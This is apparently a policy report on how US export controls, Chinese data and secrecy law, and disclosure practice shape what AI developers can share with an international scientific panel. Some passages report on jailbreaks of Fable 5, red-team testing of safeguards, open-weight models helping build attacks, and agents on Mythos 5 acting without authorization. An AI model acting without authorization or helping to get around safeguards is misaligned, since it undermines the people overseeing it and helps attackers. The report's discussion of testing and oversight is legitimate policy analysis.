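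Antitrust law gives developers little reason to insist on an industry body, because six companies that each send evidence to a panel separately are easier to defend than six that pool it first. With separate submissions, the panel could calculate the average itself and would also know about the model at 33%. The Forum's advantage over the UN Panel is that its members' lawyers have already approved its confidentiality rules.

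## What US national security law lets American developers share abroad

An American developer that sends its evidence directly to a panel avoids most of the antitrust problem, but it has to consider export law because most panel members are foreigners. The company may need the government's permission to share a document, even if its board, lawyers and head of research all approve.

### When showing a document counts as an export

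The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product, written down or not, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown.

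A developer exports technology when it emails a technical file from San Francisco to Beijing, and also when it shows the file to a foreign person in San Francisco. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, and the regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens, green card holders and refugees in the United States do not count as foreign persons. A Chinese panel member with a green card may therefore read a file that a Chinese colleague without one may not.

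Most US exports need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled items, and a company can send unlisted technology to most countries unless it has reason to suspect a forbidden user or use, such as a Chinese military intelligence service. But a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a careful company checks whether it needs a licence before sharing anything abroad.

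The regulations cover non-public technical data, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, but not published information, which is also why they largely don't apply to open weights. A developer may therefore be free to post a report on its website but need a licence to share it confidentially with a Russian scientist on a panel. The regulations also exempt manuscripts that an author intends to publish and sends to co-authors or reviewers. A panel could probably rely on this exemption for draft passages of its own report, but not for the company documents behind them.

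### Classified results and nuclear data

The government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A developer's own tests are therefore usually unclassified. If a government laboratory tests the model, however, officials may classify the results, and the developer's staff could then commit a crime by describing them to a panel, even under a confidentiality agreement. The staff might not even be able to tell the panel that they had left a finding out.

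Nuclear weapons data falls under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act restricts all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, and on producing the material they need, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it. If a tester got a model to work out a missing detail of a warhead, the log might be restricted from the moment the model wrote it, even if everyone involved worked for a private company.

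Courts have barely tested how far national security law restricts what developers can share. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material. A developer is unlikely to risk a court case over what it shares. It could tell a panel that it has a filter for nuclear questions and roughly how often the filter works, but would withhold the questions and answers.

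### The Fable and Mythos directive

In the summer of 2026 the government began restricting access to models as well as documents. It started with a voluntary scheme on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit models for government testing 30 days before general release. Officials had reportedly shortened this period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government sees models before any other partner does, and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. A developer may therefore be unable to tell a panel why officials wanted to see a particular model first.

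On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations.

Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for specified exports, and it takes effect without public consultation. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California lost access too. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

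Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The government's reasons emerged indirectly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X the next day that officials had been warned that users could jailbreak Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the warning came from Amazon, and that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion about China rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

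Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its staff had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read and repair some code, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

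The two sides agreed that some jailbreak existed but mainly disagreed about how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Outsiders could not settle this because the government published no evidence. A trusted panel with access to the demonstration might have helped, but the directive would have stopped its foreign members from trying the technique on the model.

### Why lawyers doubted the authority

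Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers found several weaknesses:

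- Technology has to be information needed to make or use some product, and Lutnick did not identify the product. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, not the model itself.
- A customer who uses a model through the developer's service receives answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
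- Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it did not have this power already.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world, including Canadians.

One customer, the legal software company Legion, tested these doubts in court. It sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Media UK reported. Commerce lifted the directive a week later, so the court had little time to rule.

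Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations, which numbered more than 100 according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to passages quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day.

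The exemption of 26 June is the most useful part of the episode for a panel. Commerce named an organization and covered its foreign staff, so it did not have to license each person separately. It could list a panel in the same way.

### What happened to foreign testers

The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the release, but the directive treated its foreign staff like any other foreigners. The exemption two weeks later did not cover the institute because, according to Chatham House, it listed only American organizations. Neither the institute nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly whether the directive interrupted a test.

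The institute's access became uncertain again after the directive ended. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-launch testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organizations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

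A likely reason emerged in late September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

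No published rule had required any of this. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, as seems likely, an informal message was enough to stop the company from sharing it with one of America's closest allies. A company would presumably be even quicker to comply if the recipient were a panel with Chinese and Russian members.

The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and can test them itself. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days because of the US directive. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would get it back. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so American law may not have been the only obstacle.

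### The rules at the end of 2026

No general licence requirement now applies to using an American AI model from abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list. Trump's officials announced that May that they would not enforce the control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips but does not restrict remote use of models.

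Commerce can still send another is-informed letter, because lifting the June directive did not settle whether it was lawful. Congress has not replaced this practice with a statute. In September senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported in late October that the proposal had stalled. Anthropic would prefer to make officials ask a court before blocking a release. Either system would at least give a developer reasons it could show to a panel.

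### Washington's view of the UN Panel

The United States let the General Assembly adopt the UN Panel's terms of reference without a vote in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

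Trump has not softened since then. When the British prime minister proposed common global principles in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He apparently objects more to multilateral bodies than to talking with rivals, since he agreed to a dialogue on AI with China the same week.

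The US government's vote against the Panel does not bind American companies, and no law forbids them to talk to the Panel. But a developer that needs a licence to share evidence has to request it from that government.

### A panel asks for three things

Suppose a panel meets in New York in January 2027. Two members live in China, one lives in Russia, and several come from Europe. No new directive is in force. The panel asks an American developer for the logs of a hacking test, then for a report on the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and finally for access to an unreleased model.

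The developer can share the score of the hacking test immediately. Nobody could learn how to build or use anything from "The model solved 83% of the tasks", so the score probably doesn't count as technology under the export rules. The logs are harder to share because the successful attempts may contain working attack code, and BIS controls some technology for developing intrusion software. BIS makes an exception for people who report flaws so that someone can repair them, but a panel does not repair software. The developer could probably show the logs to the Chinese members without a licence if it removed the code and kept the record of what the model tried and whether it cheated. The lawyers would check the rules on Russia separately because those rules have been much stricter since 2022.

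The filter report describes how to build and run software, so most of it probably counts as technology. No entry on the control list specifically covers AI filters, so the developer may not need a licence for most members. It would still have to check where they work, because BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that cannot receive American technology without a licence, including several Chinese universities. The developer should also remove any sample answers that explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, because BIS controls some of that knowledge whether a person or a model wrote it.

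Access to the model is the simplest request legally but the riskiest in practice. Logging in to a model on the developer's computers is not an export under BIS's published opinions, but it is under the reading Commerce adopted in June. The developer would probably ask the White House before agreeing. If it gave access anyway and a letter arrived in the second week of testing, the panel's foreign members would have to stop that day with half their results.

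| Evidence | No directive in force | A new letter like the one of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | No licence | No licence |
| Logs without attack code | Probably no licence, with extra checks for Russia | Probably no change, because the letter covered models |
| Filter report without pathogen details | Probably no licence, after checks on members' employers | Unclear, so a cautious lawyer would ask Commerce |
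| Access to the model | No licence under BIS's published opinions | Licence needed for every foreign member |
| Classified results or restricted nuclear data | Forbidden without government clearance | Forbidden without government clearance |

The developer could avoid most of these questions by showing its evidence only to American members. On the UN Panel, that would mean two people out of 40, plus any other members with green cards. The findings would then lose the credibility that the Panel's broad membership gives them.

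### Protection or obstruction

Hoefer gives the best argument for controls like these, which is that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new, they may not get it until an attack happens. He distinguishes this from an incremental-risk approach, which restricts a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already get elsewhere. To judge that, agencies need up-to-date knowledge of every rival model, which they may not have. A rule that restricts any model with a dangerous skill is easier to apply, but it could eventually cover almost every frontier model.

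The White House's wish to test models first is also reasonable if the testing period is short. A model that can find unknown flaws in American hospitals' software can also find them for whoever gets the model next. A delay of a few weeks would give people time to repair the worst flaws and would barely affect a panel that reports once a year.

Critics reply that the controls also keep out people who make models safer. Chatham House argued that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The British institute later described unauthorized behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, the kind of problem a second tester is meant to find. For two weeks the directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the model they might have been asked to fix. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports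 that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the decision "baffling", given the administration's willingness to loosen controls on chips for China.

The argument for controls is convincing for working attack code, ways around a safeguard and access to the most dangerous models, but weak for scores, redacted logs and general accounts of how a filter performs, which give an attacker very little. American law, as written, already permits much of this sharing. Unpredictable enforcement probably deters developers more than the rules do, because they cannot plan a year of cooperation around permission that the government may suddenly withdraw.

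A developer may cite national security when it is mainly worried about competitors, so a panel could ask which rule prevents the disclosure and whether the company has applied for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security could remove this excuse by writing a licence exception for redacted AI test records. The Export Administration Regulations already have a similar exception for exports to the international inspectors who monitor nuclear material and chemical weapons.

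## How the choice looks to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have one advantage over American ones in that their government favors the UN Panel. In the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, Beijing backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. A manager at Alibaba or DeepSeek who wants to answer the Panel's questions can therefore tell officials that doing so supports national policy.

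### What a Chinese developer could gain or lose

Foreign customers often ask whether a Chinese model is safe to use, and they may not trust an answer from the company or a Chinese regulator. A finding by the UN Panel would be more persuasive. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the Panel named DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models as important to the global supply of open-weight models.

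A Chinese developer may also want to influence how the Panel describes risk. The United States produced about 59 notable models in 2025, more than half the world's total. If American companies also supply most of the confidential evidence, the Panel may base its definition of an AI incident mainly on what goes wrong with American coding agents. A Chinese company whose agents mostly book travel and pay bills would then have to describe its incidents in categories that fit its products badly.

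The subject also seems politically safe. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported Bengio's warning about deceptive AI behaviour without disputing it.

Chinese developers mainly fear sanctions. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, saying the company's research helped modernize China's military. Nothing suggests that signing caused the listing, but signing evidently did not protect Zhipu.

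If a Chinese developer's confidential tests showed that its unreleased model could hack as well as the best American one, officials in Washington would have a new reason to restrict it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The computing records behind the tests might be even more sensitive. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. American officials could use a log of where a model was trained, and on which chips, to decide which supplier to cut off next.

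Revealing a model's weaknesses can cost its developer business. American government testers have already published unflattering results for DeepSeek's models. A competitor could also quote a panel's criticism to a bank choosing between suppliers. The developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so bad results could also hurt their share prices.

### What Chinese law lets it send abroad

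Lawyers often cite Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law as the obstacle to sharing. It forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies" without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so test results and incident logs count. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and officials can suspend its business.

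A scientific panel is very unlikely to fall under Article 36. The UN Panel belongs to no foreign state, and it cannot try cases, issue fines or order anyone to produce documents. The article would matter if an American regulator subpoenaed a Chinese developer, and perhaps if the European Union's AI Office demanded the developer's files. A developer might therefore ask the Panel to promise not to pass evidence on to regulators. Otherwise officials in Beijing could suspect the company of using scientists to get around the rule.

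Other parts of the law apply regardless of who receives the data. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it exports "important data". The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define this as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. This definition could cover a log of an AI agent breaking into a power company, but probably not a score on a public hacking test.

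The Cyberspace Administration relaxed these rules in March 2024. Under its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, a company need not treat data as important unless officials have told it to or published a notice that the data is important. Data from academic cooperation can leave China without an assessment if it contains no important data or personal information. A developer sending ordinary test results to the Panel could reasonably rely on these provisions.

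Users' conversations are harder to send. The 2024 provisions generally exempt companies that export the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people a year, but not if the information is sensitive, such as medical details. For smaller amounts of sensitive data, the company needs an official certification or a standard contract in which the foreign recipient accepts supervision by the Chinese regulator. The United Nations seems unlikely to sign such a contract. The developer would have to remove anything that could identify users.

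The State Secrets Law is a greater worry because its limits are less clear. The version in force since May 2024 covers scientific and technological secrets, as well as those of defence and diplomacy, if disclosing them could harm the country's security or interests. A private company's routine tests are not normally state secrets, but tests it ran for the army or a ministry might be. China's Criminal Law also punishes people who illegally give foreigners "intelligence", ordinarily with five to ten years in prison. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court extended this term to unpublished matters of national security that nobody has classified.

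In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for his part in the sale of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that officials had classified the database only after the sale. An AI engineer who remembers the case will want written permission before she sends a panel anything about infrastructure or defence.

Developers may need permission under a separate rule to share training methods abroad. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export*. In 2020 it added personalized recommendation, the technology behind TikTok's feed, and some AI interfaces such as speech recognition. The July 2025 revision had no entry specifically for large language models. A company must get official consent before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign recipient over a restricted technology,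 and officials have 30 working days to decide.

The licensing rules apply to transfers through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", so a lawyer could argue that they do not cover a free submission to scientists, but a cautious company would ask anyway. In January 2026 the ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, complied with these and other rules.

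| Evidence | Main Chinese rule | Could the developer send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on ordinary tests | None specific | Probably yes |
| Incident log with users' conversations | Personal information rules | Yes, once nobody in it is identifiable |
| Log of an attack on infrastructure | Important data and state secrets | Only after asking officials |
| Training method | Technology catalogue | Only with a licence if the catalogue lists the technology |

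China also has a rough equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or company gives a controlled item to a foreigner, even if the item never leaves China. The law would therefore still apply if a developer invited the Panel to read controlled files in Hangzhou.

### What Chinese firms disclose now

The Chinese government already holds much of what a panel would want. The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 such services. Inspectors can also require a company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

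The tests behind these filings follow guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and that has since become a national standard. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put a sample of 1,000 to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination or illegal advice, so a panel would learn little from a high score about whether the model can disable its own monitoring.

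The filings stay confidential, and the Interim Measures forbid officials from leaking trade secrets they learn during inspections. A panel that wants the test results has to ask the company or persuade the Chinese government to release a summary.

Chinese firms have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with a government research institute, published its *AI Safety Commitments*. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study the risks of advanced systems. A revised version in July 2025 added commitments on international cooperation and covered frontier risks in more detail.

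The commitments set no level of danger at which a company must stop and no penalty for breaking them. The follow-up seems to have produced mainly descriptions of company practice, which are of some use to a panel but cannot replace test results. Zhipu had also promised in Seoul to publish a risk framework by the February 2025 Paris summit but missed that date. By the end of 2025, no leading Chinese developer had published a full framework of its own.

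In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the most detailed one from China. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, and reported that none had crossed its red lines. This shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests and publish the results, but they did not need developers' secrets because they mostly tested models that anyone could already use.

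Chinese developers have taken little part in official international testing. In November 2024, the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes whose members ran joint tests, but China was not a member. No Chinese developer has announced the kind of pre-release access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes.

### The dialogue with Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI again in September 2026, during wider trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led those talks. The two countries' leaders then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while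 the Chinese government said it would take place in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

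The promised exchange was separate from the Shenzhen summit. Gilad Abiri described it in Caixin on 24 November as still to come, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day.

Neither government mentioned confidential company evidence when it announced the dialogue. Bessent came closest on 10 November, when he said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials can compare methods without showing each other any company's results. China's public summary did not list testing as a topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

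The incident channel could need company evidence sooner. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its leading companies report serious incidents at home, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. As of mid-November, neither side had said publicly which incidents would count or who would staff the channel.

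A Chinese developer might prefer this channel to the Panel because its own government would decide what the Americans saw. The Panel would gain nothing from this channel unless both governments agreed to share what they learned with it.

### Two panel members and an organization in Shanghai

The Panel's two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Haitao Song, the president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. They serve in a personal capacity, so a developer cannot rely on them for government clearance of documents. They could still explain to the Panel what a Chinese filing contains and which questions a company could answer without a licence. Alibaba's rivals may not want Wang to read their unreleased results because of his history with the company.

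A Chinese developer might instead send evidence to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. This would carry little political risk, and the files could stay in China, although letting foreign staff read them would raise the same export questions. The proposal stressed development and cooperation and set out no procedure for receiving company secrets.

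American developers would be very unlikely to contribute evidence. An organization with only Chinese evidence would have the opposite problem to the Frontier Model Forum, which lacks Chinese evidence, and nobody could check whether the two sides measured the same risks in the same way. The organization could still help if it gave the UN Panel its test methods along with its findings.

### Do Chinese firms share only what the state approves?

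Chinese developers publicly release model weights and technical papers, and no general rule requires them to get approval before publishing each paper. In 2025, Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey, though the institute is American and often critical of AI developers.

The claim is much closer to the truth for confidential evidence. Officials have wide discretion over what counts as important data or intelligence, and the penalties fall on individuals as well as companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A company would probably ask officials before sending an unpublished hacking log to the Panel, even if no law clearly required it. If the Panel receives nothing, it cannot tell whether officials refused or the company was afraid to ask.

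Some people in China want more outside checking. The Fudan article argues that "relying solely on corporate self-assessment is far from enough" and calls for third-party assessments and common channels for reporting incidents. A developer could cite such views when it asks for permission to share evidence.

American firms are now in a similar position with their most dangerous evidence. After the Fable and Mythos directive and the White House's request to keep new models from British testers, an American developer would also ask its government before giving a foreign panel access to an unreleased model. It might be less likely than a Chinese developer to get permission, since Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and Beijing supports the Panel.

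A company can do more after a refusal in the United States than in China. Anthropic publicly disputed the directive, and one of its customers challenged it in court. In China, Article 24 of the Data Security Law makes national security review decisions final, and a developer that publicly criticized one would take a considerable risk.

A panel could treat Chinese and American developers alike by asking every developer that declines a request to choose one of three answers: it chose not to share, a government stopped it, or it cannot say. Many Chinese firms would presumably choose the last answer, and after the summer of 2026 some American firms might too.

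## How the choice looks to open-weight developers

A panel does not need permission from DeepSeek or Alibaba to test many of their models, because anyone can download the weights. Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) also release open-weight models. Meta and the French developer Mistral publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. None of these companies can use access to a published model to bargain with a panel. But a developer's records of how it built and tested the model stay private unless it shares them.

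### What outsiders have learned from the weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American and British testing institutes published results in July. Staff at CAISI, the American institute, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). They compared GLM-5.2 with versions of American models that had their outer safeguards switched off, which only Anthropic and OpenAI could have supplied.

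CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or whether attackers could hijack it.

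To measure how far open models trail closed ones, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the best closed models released four and five months before them. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

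A panel can cite all of this without signing a confidentiality agreement or showing a draft to Z.ai's lawyers. However, the results arrived after the release, and AISI also planned to wait until Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights before testing it in the same way. Open-weight developers can therefore still decide whether to give early access. That access matters more than it does for a closed model, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

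### What stays inside the company

The dispute over GLM-5.2's origins shows that a model's weights can leave questions about its training unsettled. Researchers at Graphistry, a security software company, suggested that Z.ai had illegally trained the model on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. A model can resemble another because its developer deliberately trained it on the other model's answers, or because it learned from web pages that already contained them. Z.ai's training records would show which happened, but the weights alone probably can't.

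Few open developers publish such records. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks developers for an account of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included this account. Developers also rarely release training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Without that code, outsiders cannot repeat the training to see what a different choice would have done.

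Rejected safeguards are even harder to detect. A developer might remove virology papers from its training data, find that the model then answers ordinary medical questions badly, and put the papers back. Outsiders could test how well the finished model answers questions about viruses, but they would not learn that a safer version had existed. The developer's lawyers would worry about a record of this decision as much as about the engineer's memo.

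| Evidence | Can outsiders get it from the weights? | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and structure of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on outsiders' own tests | Yes, after release | Only if it ran similar tests |
| Sources and filtering of training data | At most in fragments | Yes |
| Tests before release and rejected safeguards | No | Yes |
| Conversations on the developer's own service | No | Yes, if it keeps logs |
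| Use of copies that other people run | No | Mostly not |

The last row covers evidence that the developer does not have, so no confidentiality agreement can give a panel access to it. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model more than 10.9 million times by September 2025. DeepSeek can read conversations in its own app, but it cannot see what happens on a copy in someone else's data centre. The download count is a poor guide to use, since one copy may serve thousands of people and another may never be used. Anyone planning an attack has good reason to avoid the developer's app, so DeepSeek's incident logs would probably not include the worst misuse. A panel would have to ask the cloud companies that host copies, and the victims.

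### What peer review got out of DeepSeek

DeepSeek went further than most developers by submitting R1 to the journal *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used and added details about safety. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, which CGTN reported as about $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

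In the paper, DeepSeek also rated the bare model's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably higher when a separate filter checked the conversation. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service and does not come with the weights, so people who download the model get the lower safety level unless they build a filter themselves.

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers of DeepSeek's paper, said that the company "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, objects that the paper lists how many maths problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where the data came from or whether it raised copyright issues. According to the post, the safety tests were thorough but static, so they do not cover attackers who change their approach when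 something fails.

The reviewers had some leverage because DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature* and the journal could have declined to publish it. A panel has nothing comparable to offer. It could still use the same procedure, sending written questions and publishing the developer's replies. But peer review is evidence of what DeepSeek will disclose publicly, and a company that publishes its methods may still refuse to show anyone a failed safety test.

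### Whether open developers disclose more

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) distinguishes open models, whose weights are public, from transparent companies, which disclose significant information about their practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other American universities, measures transparency by checking whether companies publish each of 100 items of information about their main model.

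*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies. The average fell from 58 to about 41 points in a year, but the researchers had also made their criteria stricter, which may explain some of the fall.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed models about 35. IBM, with 95 points, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, with 66, account for the whole lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), average about 30, slightly less than the closed developers. IBM also has less to protect than these three. It sells mainly to businesses, and it put the total cost of a small model in its Granite series at $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model.

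The scores for individual topics are more useful to a panel than the totals.

| Share of items disclosed | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| How people use the model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

The three open developers did well at disclosing facts that anyone could largely work out from the weights, but badly at disclosing risks and use, which a panel most needs to know about. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the silence on risks is that publishing such results could make lawsuits more likely. Results on capabilities help sell the product.

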